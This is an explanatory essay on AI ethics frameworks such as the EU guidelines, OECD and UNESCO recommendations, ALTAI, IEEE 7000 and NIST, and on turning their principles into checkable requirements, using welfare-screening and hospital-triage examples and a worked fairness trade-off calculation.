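# AI ethics frameworks in high-risk deployments: what they guide and what they cannot enforce

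## Ethics frameworks, high-risk deployments and enforceable protection

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles for artificial intelligence, often with guidance on applying them. It creates no legal duties of its own. Governments, companies, universities and international bodies have issued dozens of these frameworks since 2016. Most share the principles that AI systems should be fair, safe and open to inspection, that they should respect privacy, and that people should keep control of important decisions. Organisations that plan to use AI where a mistake could deprive someone of their income, liberty or life often check their plans against such a framework.

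A city might consider using an algorithm to choose which welfare applicants to investigate. In the vocabulary of AI regulation, the software company that builds the system would be the provider, and the city would be the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The system would score every new application, and the city would investigate the applicants with the highest scores. They would have to provide bank statements, might receive a home visit, and would wait for money that some of them need that week. How much would a list of ethical principles help the official in charge?

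A list of ethical principles gives some guidance to a city that uses an algorithm to flag benefit applicants for investigation. Fairness implies that the city should check whether the system flags some groups more than others. Transparency suggests telling applicants that an algorithm played a part, and human oversight suggests having an investigator settle each case. But the list does not specify how many honest applicants the city may investigate for each wrongful payment it prevents, which groups to compare, or how much accuracy to give up for a fairer result. An applicant who missed a month's rent because of a false alarm also cannot enforce the list in court. Both gaps exist because a principle is a general statement of what matters, which leaves open what to do in a given case and who answers for it.

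### Where the lists came from

Many current lists of AI ethics principles descend from medical ethics. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Writers on AI adopted these four largely unchanged. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt has objected that medicine already had professional bodies and malpractice law to back up its principles.

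Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, professional societies, international organisations and others. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

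Jobin and colleagues' count of principles supports a weaker claim than global consensus. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The categories are also wide. "Justice and fairness" covers absence of bias, diversity, access to benefits and the chance to challenge a decision, so two documents counted in the 68 could set quite different requirements for the welfare office. Transparency is similarly broad. Depending on the document, it could mean disclosing source code, how an organisation uses data, a system's limits or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions were proposed mostly by companies.

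In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) worried about a "market for principles" in which an organisation shops around for the list that suits it. They drew 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a House of Lords committee, and argued that all of them fit under five headings. Four are the principles of medical ethics. The fifth, which they call explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The addition makes sense for the welfare city, since an applicant who cannot find out why the system flagged her has no basis for arguing that the flag was unfair.

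These lists overlap, but they were not all developed independently. Floridi chaired AI4People, a European forum that adopted the five principles, and sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Floridi and Cowls report that the expert group largely adopted the five as well, and that its guidelines then influenced the OECD's. They also note that their six documents all came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with a global scope. Agreement among the later frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the five principles are the right ones, though it does help someone who knows one framework understand the others.

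### The frameworks that organisations now cite

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. As the legal scholar Sartor (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, summarises them, the guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and add seven requirements:

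- human agency and oversight, so that people stay in charge of the system
- technical robustness and safety, which covers accuracy and resistance to attack
- privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency, including decisions that someone can trace and explain
- diversity and fairness, without unfair bias
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability, including audits and redress

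The word "requirement" overstates what these are. To someone building or buying a system, a requirement is a specific demand that somebody can check, and "transparency" is not yet specific enough to check. EU lawmakers seem to agree, since they call the seven "non-binding ethical principles" in *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act (an introductory paragraph that explains the law without imposing duties).

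No state had to sign these guidelines, and developers and deployers adopt them voluntarily. The High-Level Expert Group on AI mainly asks them to examine their own practices. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes an assessment list for this purpose in the third chapter of the guidelines. After a pilot with more than 350 participants, the group turned the list into a tool, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), in which organisations evaluate their own answers.

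Governments back the second framework, a set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The first adherents were the OECD's then 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). When ministers revised the text in May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

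Adherents commit themselves to promote five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD also asks governments to fund research, build up shared data and computing resources, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with each other. In the 2024 revision, ministers added more on misinformation, misuse, and people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. The provision most useful to the welfare city is under transparency, where the OECD says that people harmed by a system's output should get information that lets them challenge it.

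The OECD's members adopted its AI principles as a Recommendation, which is "not legally binding", rather than as a Decision, which is. A Recommendation expresses a political commitment, and adherents may expect one another to do their best to follow it. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning rules that states or organisations endorse but that no court applies as binding. The OECD's page *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* cites over 1,000 policy initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions that followed the principles by May 2023. Governments reported those initiatives themselves, to a database that includes strategies and policies of every kind, so the figure better measures how widely officials know the principles than how well the principles protect anyone. In February 2026 the OECD released guidance for multinational companies on checking their AI activities for harm,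 which is also non-binding, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the OECD published and why now*.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has the widest membership. All 193 member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency, including the UK and China, adopted it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. It contains four values and ten principles, and is in places far more specific than the OECD text. Under it, member states should introduce impact assessments, which are structured studies, done before a system is used, of whom it may harm, how badly, and what to do about it. People should know when AI has informed a decision. If the decision affects their rights, they should have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a designated staff member who has the power to correct it. A human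 should have the final say when a decision is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, and nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

Member states apply the UNESCO recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Three days after the vote, Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the 193 member states include countries known to use AI for the surveillance that the text rejects. Those governments could endorse the recommendation and continue that surveillance without breaching any legal obligation under it.

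### What makes a deployment high-risk

In ordinary use, a high-risk deployment is one where an AI system's failure or misuse can seriously harm health, safety, rights or shared interests. The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" as a narrower legal category. The welfare algorithm qualifies in the ordinary sense because a false alarm can leave a household without money. A mistaken face match can send police to arrest the wrong man. A hospital model that ranks patients by urgency can put someone with unusual heart attack symptoms at the back of the queue. A bank may refuse a mortgage because of a credit score that its own staff cannot explain, and an army that relies on software to propose targets may bomb a house full of civilians. Such harms can fall on one person, a group or a whole society. For example, people may stay away from a protest because they expect cameras to identify them.

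Risk depends more on how software is used than on the software itself. A city can use the same language model to draft its newsletter and the letter that stops someone's benefits. It also matters a good deal how hard the harm is to undo, which is presumably why UNESCO singles out irreversible decisions as ones where a human should have the final say. Another factor is whether the people affected have alternatives. A shopper who dislikes a website's recommendations can go elsewhere, but a welfare applicant usually has only one city to apply to.

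### What people can do with a framework

To begin with, a framework gives the city's official a common language. Her lawyers, the supplier's engineers and a claimants' association can all discuss human oversight before they agree on what it should involve. Legislators have also benefited from shared language. The definition of an AI system that the OECD adopted in November 2023 and the one in the EU AI Act share most of their wording, which makes it easier for a company to work out which rules apply to its product.

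Developers may not use this common language, though. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found "ethics" or a variant in only 16. "Safe" and related words appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The study covers only one company, and a word count cannot show that OpenAI neglects fairness or privacy, since its staff may discuss them under other names. Still, an official who brings the seven EU headings to a meeting with a leading developer will probably need to restate some of them in the developer's terms.

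A framework is also useful because the official can consult it before the city has spent anything. UNESCO asks anyone who chooses an AI method to show that it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, compatible with human rights and scientifically well founded. When she considers whether the welfare scheme is proportionate, she might ask whether clearer application forms would prevent as many wrongful payments as scoring would. The city would also have to pay the staff member with power to correct decisions, and it can find money for that salary more easily before it signs a contract than after launch.

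Floridi and Cowls hoped that their principles would become a framework for laws and technical standards. Something similar happened in Europe. The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, the Commission proposed an AI regulation in April 2021, and in Recital 27 of the final Act lawmakers ask the drafters of codes of conduct to build on the seven principles. A city can do the same on a small scale. For example, it could take the OECD's line about information that lets people challenge an output and put it in the purchase contract, with a deadline and a format for providing that information.

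A serious objection to ethics frameworks is that they can keep binding law from being passed. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and argued that companies use theirs to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough. Poullet (2021), in *About some international documents relating to the ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that ethics could serve as an "alibi" for rejecting binding rules, and thinks the OECD Recommendation is open to that reading, whatever its quality. In Europe, the guidelines came first and the statute followed, which counts against any general claim that ethics frameworks prevent legislation. But nobody can say whether a tougher statute would have arrived sooner without the guidelines.

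Frameworks are also useful to critics. *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch eight days after the UNESCO vote, praised the passages on mass surveillance and the rights of affected people and complained that the Commission's draft AI Act had nothing comparable. EU governments had just voted for those passages, which presumably made it awkward to call them unreasonable in Brussels. A local newspaper could similarly hold the welfare city to its own published principles.

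Some ethically questionable uses of AI are legal, sometimes for good reason. Sartor gives the example of targeted advertising that is plainly manipulative but not aggressive or misleading enough to break consumer law. That does not settle whether legislators should ban it, because enforcement is costly and its results are uncertain. He is also wary of a broad legal duty on online platforms to fight all hate speech, which could damage free expression, although he thinks one can argue that platforms have an ethical duty to do so. He argues that if the law enforced every ethical demand, the state would interfere in people's lives constantly and on matters where they deeply disagree. So some conduct will always be lawful but wrong. The law may well permit the city to score every applicant, but the official will still have to consider whether it is ethical to treat people who ask for help as suspects.

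### The parts of enforceable protection

Enforceable protection has five parts: a binding duty, a named party that owes it, someone with authority to rule on a breach, a sanction for the party in breach, and a remedy for the person harmed. If any part is missing, the protection fails. If the duty falls on everyone involved in AI, the city and its supplier can blame each other. Without an outside adjudicator, the city judges its own compliance. Without a remedy, the applicant cannot recover the rent she missed, even if a regulator fines the city heavily.

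Sartor's account of rights explains why the remedy needs separate attention. Under the interest theory, a person has a right when someone else owes a duty for the sake of that person's interest. The rival will theory bases rights on control, in particular the power to waive the duty or have it enforced. Sartor uses the interest theory and adds such powers to it. He observes that many duties serve the public at large. A general obligation to make AI systems robust or environmentally friendly does not seem to give any individual a right, because a company can breach it without affecting anyone in particular. An applicant might therefore have no claim based solely on the city's system falling short of the legal standard for robustness.

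The table shows five possible forms of a single demand, that an applicant should learn why the system selected her. The entries describe the usual case, but legal systems differ.

| Form of the demand | Binding duty? | Who owes it | Who rules on a breach | Sanction | Remedy for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle: AI should be transparent | No | No one in particular | No one | None | None |
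| Company pledge: the supplier promises publicly to explain its scores | Rarely | The supplier | The supplier itself; informally, press and customers | Loss of reputation or business | Rarely any |
| Contract clause: the supplier must give the city reasons for each score | Yes | The supplier, to the city | A court or arbitrator, if the city complains | Damages or termination | Usually none, as she is not a party |
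| Statute: the city must give reasons to each person selected | Yes | The city | A regulator or court | Fines or orders | Depends on the statute |
| Constitutional right: a fair procedure | Yes | Usually the state | A court | The court annuls the decision or the law behind it | A new decision, sometimes compensation, if she can bring a case |

Hagendorff acknowledges that breaching ethical principles can bring sanctions, such as reputational damage or exclusion from a professional body, but he considers them weak, and the top two rows support his view. The measures in the lower rows have more force, but the increase is uneven. The contract clause fully binds the supplier but may not help the applicant if the city chooses not to complain. A constitutional right outranks a statute, but its wording can be as general as that of an ethical principle, and it usually gives her a claim against the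 city but not the supplier.

A single term can also cover several of the rows. Sartor points out that "the right to privacy" often refers at once to a moral claim, the obligations of states under human rights treaties, a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and detailed duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When the official finds privacy on her list of principles, she can look up which of these apply to the city and who enforces them. She will probably find much less if she does the same for "well-being".

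## Turning principles into requirements that can be checked

A hospital that wants software to rank emergency patients by urgency will find "human agency and oversight" at the top of the EU expert group's list, but it can't test a product against that phrase. The hospital has to turn the principle into a norm, which states what people in this setting should do, and then turn the norm into requirements for the software and the staff. Each requirement needs a test that specifies what counts as failure.

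The philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls the upper part of this chain a values hierarchy. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, applies his hierarchy to autonomy. One norm under autonomy is that designers should not steer users' decisions. A requirement under that norm is that the product always shows users their options, with the pros and cons of each. IoF2020 adds that the steps between layers are not deductive. Someone has to decide that showing the pros and cons is the right requirement for autonomy, and that decision may be wrong.

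### Human oversight in a hospital triage system

Suppose the software reads a new patient's symptoms, vital signs and medical record and assigns a priority from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). A reasonable norm for human oversight is that a clinician who has seen the patient should be able to change the priority before a delay does harm. The table turns this norm into requirements and tests. All figures about this hospital are invented.

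| Question | Requirement | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may overrule the software? | Any triage nurse or emergency doctor on shift may raise a priority alone. Lowering one takes two clinicians, including a doctor. | Testers log in under every staff role and try both changes. | Any role can do more or less than the rule allows. |
| Within what time? | A nurse confirms or changes each priority within 5 minutes. If she does not, the system alerts the nurse in charge. | The hospital checks the time stamps for every patient over two weeks. | Nurses miss the limit for more than 2% of patients, or any alert fails. |
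| With what information? | The nurse enters her own priority before she sees the software's. The screen then shows the main reasons for the score and any missing data. | Twenty nurses each assess 10 simulated patients. Of the 200 scores, 40 are deliberately wrong. | More than 4 of the 40 wrong scores go uncorrected. |
| How often does someone audit overrides? | Each month a senior doctor from another department reviews all overrides and 100 randomly chosen scores that nurses accepted. | The hospital's safety board checks the review and what changed because of it. | A review is over two weeks late, or nobody is responsible for acting on a finding. |

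The rule on who may overrule the computer is different for raising and lowering a patient's priority, because a patient could die in the waiting room if a nurse wrongly lowers it, whereas wrongly raising it makes others wait a little longer. The nurse enters her own priority before seeing the computer's because people who have already seen a computer's answer tend to agree with it.

Meeting the time limit depends partly on staffing. A nurse who receives 12 patients an hour has five minutes for each. On an evening with 20 arrivals an hour, she has three, and software cannot make up the two-minute difference. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, classifies measures as technical, organisational or both. Most rows of the table are both. For instance, the two-clinician rule is a hospital policy that the software also has to enforce.

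Someone also has to justify the thresholds, including why the hospital should tolerate 4 missed errors out of 40. A sensible justification would compare that figure with the mistakes nurses make without the software, so the hospital needs to measure those mistakes before it installs anything.

When people object to a requirement, it can help to return to the value behind it. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts an example that van de Poel gave in a 2020 lecture. Dutch engineers first planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, with a solid dam. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The value behind the plan was safety from flooding, and a solid dam was only one way to achieve it. The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land and kept the water salty.

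### Why competent people specify a principle differently

The philosopher Henry Richardson called the step from general to particular norms "specification" in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). He offered it as an alternative to deducing an answer from a rule and to weighing principles by intuition. Specifying a norm means narrowing it by adding details such as who should act, when, how and towards whom. The added details must be relevant to the original norm, and anyone who satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original.

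The requirement "A nurse can change the priority within five minutes" meets both conditions, but "A manager can read the scores the next day" does not, because a hospital could meet this requirement while clinicians had no control over who waited. A rule that only nurses on permanent contracts may override the software would need a reason connected with oversight.

Many different norms can meet these conditions. Richardson advises adopting the one that fits best with the other norms one accepts on reflection. So two people who accept the same principle and reason well can reach different specifications because their other norms differ.

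The head of the emergency department might want a nurse to confirm every score, while the patient safety officer might want an experienced nurse to watch the whole queue and step in when something looks wrong. The EU expert group calls the first arrangement human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in every decision, and the second human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system as it runs. Its third option, human-in-command, covers the power to decide when to use the system, or whether to use it at all. If the two colleagues disagree about a fact, such as whether a nurse still reads the screen on her sixtieth confirmation of the shift, a simulation can help.

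They may also disagree about what oversight is for, which no simulation can settle. Having nurses confirm every score catches few errors once they start clicking through without checking, but it still has value if the purpose is to have a named person answer for each decision.

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports an experiment in which different ethical theories led people to different perspectives on the same technology. The requirements will therefore depend on who helps to write them and what those people have read. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp accepts this kind of variation, arguing that principles are supposed to leave discretion and that a judgement within their limits is not arbitrary. That is fair to the two colleagues, but only one of the arrangements can apply to patients. The hospital should at least record which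 one it chose, who chose it and why it rejected the other, so that a later reviewer can dispute the decision.

### ALTAI and Ethics by Design

The easiest method to start with is ALTAI, a self-assessment list from the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group asks whether the people who oversee a system have had specific training, whether there is a way to detect and respond to adverse effects, and whether there is a "stop button" or a safe procedure for aborting an operation. It recommends that a mixed team answer, including developers, front-line staff and procurement officers.

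These are good questions, but the hospital could answer yes to all of them with only a ten-minute training video, a complaints inbox and a switch in the IT department. ALTAI lets the organisation decide how much training is enough, who may stop the system and how fast it must stop.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI made its assessment list more specific after a trial. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes how the trial gathered feedback through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum. In response, the group shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations and cut adjectives that were open to interpretation.

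ALTAI's output is a set of answers. The web version also charts a score for each of the seven requirements and can generate recommendations, with mixed results. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* covers three health pilots. Their teams found the tool easy to use but its recommendations long and hard to apply, so the researchers wrote a new list. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team got one of its lower scores for human oversight but no recommendation for improving it. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* tried ALTAI on a hospital tool and concluded that the list becomes very useful only when the assessors share some training and adapt the questions to their sector. No outsider checks the answers unless the organisation invites one, and the expert group expressly refuses to guarantee that a system assessed with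 ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

Ethics by Design gives developers tasks during the work. Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the main guidance at the European Commission's request, for research projects that seek EU funding. They describe five layers, from ethical principles through requirements and guidelines to a team's own development method and its tools. They then divide development into six phases and attach 63 tasks:

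- setting objectives: 2 tasks
- specifying requirements: 5
- high-level design: 21
- collecting and preparing data: 6
- detailed design and development: 21
- testing and evaluation: 8

The triage developer would address human oversight at several stages. During high-level design, the team plans how people will understand and override decisions, and how the system will record its decisions for later review. During development, it builds the audit controls. In testing, it checks whether users understand what the system's output means, and treats an unmet ethical requirement as seriously as a software bug. The resulting records and documented design choices give an auditor much more to examine than a questionnaire does.

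Dainow and Brey recommend ethics advisers and designs that outsiders can audit, but their guidance is neither mandatory for applicants nor official EU policy. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, criticises the approach as unenforceable and notes that it specifies what developers should do but not how to do it. For example, developers should design a way for humans to override decisions, but the hospital still has to supply the five minutes, the two clinicians and the 40 planted errors. The guidance is also unfinished in places. Its privacy section still contains what looks like a reviewer's comment asking for more specific advice on different types of data.

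### IEEE 7000 and the NIST framework

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for finding and handling ethical concerns during design. Dainow and Brey start from six fixed principles, but a team that follows IEEE 7000 asks the people affected what matters to them. Patients might raise something that isn't on any official list, such as not having to describe symptoms aloud in a crowded waiting room. The team then ranks these values, derives requirements from them and keeps a register so that anyone can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

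An organisation can assess its own conformity with the standard or bring in an outside assessor. Either way, conformity shows that the team followed the process, but not that the values were well chosen or that the finished system is consistent with them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* describes it as covering a system's whole life. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibilities and set policy), map (understand the context and the risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (act on them). Within these functions, an organisation should define roles for human oversight and document how oversight works. Organisations typically produce a set of policies, a record of risks with measurements, and a plan for dealing with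 those risks.

NIST does not certify anyone, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The triage hospital would learn from the framework that it needs a limit on tolerable errors and a person responsible for that limit, but it would have to choose the limit and the person itself.

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, argues that the IEEE 7000 series and the NIST framework give high-level guidance without enough operational controls. He proposes pass-or-fail gates at each stage of a system's life. One gate checks performance and safety figures, another checks legal and procedural duties, and a third checks carbon and water budgets. A model that fails a gate is stopped automatically, which is useful because people may be reluctant to stop a project themselves. Somebody must still choose the thresholds, and Catapang has set out how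 to evaluate the scheme but has not yet done so.

### What teams do with principles

Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and discussed the results with four industry experts. They concluded that teams do not apply ethical guidelines enough in daily engineering and lack operational guidance for doing so. The sample was small and came largely from online forums and the researchers' contacts. About half of the survey respondents worked in software development and only 27.5% in both software and AI, so the study is weak evidence about teams that build high-risk AI.

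Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software, and developers give them standing instructions in configuration files. In a much larger study, *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects for statements that match any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Two language models classified the files, and the researchers compared the results with human labels for 1,055 files. The models found matching statements in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the flagged files were relevant and that the models caught about 89% of the relevant ones, which would put the true share of relevant files at roughly 38%.

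Accountability appeared in 20.6% of files, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%. Fairness appeared in 5.6%, and contestability, the chance to challenge a decision, in only 1.2%.

Gao and colleagues then analysed 702 samples by hand and found that many were concrete. One project limits an agent to ten proposed changes per operator per day so that human reviewers can keep up. Anyone can check whether an agent has followed that rule, which counts against the common complaint that ethical principles are too abstract for engineers to use.

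The problem is that the files made some parts of each principle concrete and left out others. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 instructed the agent to get approval before acting, but only 15 called for a person to review its output. The 93 files on fairness covered matters such as translation and access for disabled users, but none dealt with discrimination or bias. Across all the samples, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or community members, and 20% mentioned end users or society.

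Some of this is unsurprising, because these are instructions for writing code in open projects, many of which presumably never make decisions about people. The researchers also counted any rule that matched a principle, so an instruction to keep passwords out of the code counts as ethics even if the developer thought of it as ordinary good practice. Still, a hospital that let its engineers derive the requirements alone might well get the same result, with careful rules for the people who build the system and few for the patients.

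Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions, nearly all of which are prose that an agent can ignore. Only 1.4% of the files with ethical content were permission settings, scripts that run automatically or similar files, some of which can block an action. The method may have missed rules that exist only as code. In the hospital, a policy that two clinicians must agree to lower a priority likewise depends on tired people remembering it, unless the software refuses to make the change with a single login.

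### How requirements fail

A hospital cannot fail a requirement such as "The system allows appropriate human oversight where relevant", because the hospital decides what is appropriate and relevant. Dainow and Brey's checklist also qualifies human oversight with "when relevant", which is reasonable in guidance for every kind of AI project but useless in a hospital's specification. To test a requirement, the hospital can separately ask two people on the project to describe an event that would breach it. If they cannot, or if they describe incompatible events, the requirement is still too vague to check.

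A measurable proxy can also replace the value it stands for. Suppose the hospital reports how often nurses override the software. In one month the software scores 3,000 patients and gets 150 wrong. Nurses override 60 scores, 45 of them correctly. A manager could present the 2% override rate as proof that the software is accurate or that the nurses are alert. But an auditor who reads only the overrides will see that three quarters were justified and miss the 105 wrong scores that the nurses accepted.

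The table therefore also requires a review of accepted scores. An auditor who checks a random sample of 100 of the 2,940 accepted scores should expect to find three or four wrong ones, and has only about a 3% chance of finding none. Setting a target for the override rate would make the problem worse, since nurses could meet it by moving a few patients from 4 to 3. A measure is probably a bad proxy if it improves while the harm it is meant to track stays the same, so the hospital should also track how many patients deteriorate while they wait.

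The London policy institute Chatham House goes further and argues that no testable number can capture fairness or trustworthiness. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as proof of oversight, but a failure is still informative. If nurses miss 15 of the 40 planted errors, the hospital can tell that it has too little oversight, even without a complete theory of what oversight is.

Finally, a team may fill in its checklist after the design is fixed. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) presents AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Its developers assessed it with ALTAI and got their lowest score, 3.66, for human agency and oversight. In response, they added a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect for human autonomy, but this does not help a dentist correct an estimate they doubt. The developers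 concluded that nothing needed to change for five of the seven requirements. When an assessment leads only to added text, it probably came too late to affect the design, and comparing the dates of the assessment and the design will usually confirm this.

When a hospital buys a finished triage product, the supplier has already made the design choices. Dainow and Brey hold that whoever uses an AI system must answer for its ethical quality, even if another company built it. They suggest asking the vendor to explain its oversight mechanisms and show samples of its documentation. Before choosing a supplier, the hospital should do this and run the test with the 40 planted errors on each shortlisted product. A product that shows its score before the nurse can enter her own would be hard to change after the hospital has signed.

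## Choosing between principles that conflict

A city that uses an algorithm to flag welfare applicants could turn every ethical principle into a testable requirement and still find that no system meets them all. To check whether the algorithm flags immigrants too often, the city needs to know which applicants are immigrants, but a privacy requirement may forbid it to collect that information. The most accurate model may produce scores that nobody can explain to an applicant. Fairness requirements can also conflict with each other, because treating two groups equally in one respect can make it mathematically impossible to treat them equally in another.

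Ethics frameworks list principles without ranking them. *Consider tensions and absolute rights*, an online guide, quotes the EU expert group's view that there is "no fixed solution" when its principles conflict and that organisations should deliberate accountably. The group's example is predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involves surveillance that limits people's liberty and privacy. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces the group's further advice to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the trade-off and evaluate the risk to each principle. An official who follows this advice will document the choice well but must still decide which principle takes priority.

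### Conflicts that better design can reduce

Some conflicts are less severe than they look. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that result from current technology or institutions.

The conflict between privacy and bias testing is partly of the latter kind. A national statistics office that already knows applicants' countries of birth could match that data with the city's flags and return only a total for each group, so the city would never see anyone's background. This works less well for a group of 12 people, because the total might reveal who they are and would be too small to prove much.

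Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into a model, but it can worsen bias. Moraes cites a theoretical argument that no model can satisfy both differential privacy and common fairness measures while remaining usefully accurate. He also cites an experiment in which careful tuning reduced the unfairness without much loss of accuracy, so a developer should probably measure the conflict before accepting it.

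Accuracy and explanation can also conflict. A House of Lords committee proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but cannot meet that standard, and that everyone involved might still want to use them. This is a good objection in medicine, where a patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. It is weaker for the welfare applicant, who needs reasons to contest the flag. The city should also find out how much accuracy it would lose by using an explainable model. If an explainable model catches 175 wrongful payments and an opaque one catches 180, the explainable model is clearly the better choice.

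### The fairness conflict in numbers

The conflict between different ideas of fairness is a strict trade-off. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for welfare. Some are ineligible, and the system tries to flag them. Four quantities describe how it does in each group:

- the base rate, p, is the share of applicants who are ineligible
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of eligible applicants whom the system flags
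- the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ineligible applicants whom it misses
- the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged applicants who are ineligible

In this invented example, the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The positive predictive value is 50% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 200 | 100 |
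| Ineligible and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Ineligible and missed | 80 | 40 |
| Eligible applicants | 800 | 900 |
| Eligible but flagged | 120 | 60 |
| FPR | 15% | 6.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since half of the flagged applicants in each group are ineligible. But an eligible person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an eligible person in group B.

The gap follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, pN are ineligible, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. It also flags (1 − p)N × FPR eligible people. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. The number of false alarms is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for false alarms equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives:

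FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

This is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group B, with only the base rate differing between them.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that if base rates differ and PPV is equal, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. The city could lower group A's FPR to 6.7% and keep PPV at 50%, but only by missing 73% of ineligible applicants in group A, compared with 40% in group B. The exception is a system that raises no false alarms, because its FPR is zero whatever the base rate. A better but imperfect system would reduce the number of false alarms without making the FPRs equal. With a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, there would be 30 false alarms in group A and 15 in group B, and group A's FPR would still be 2.25 times as high as group B's.

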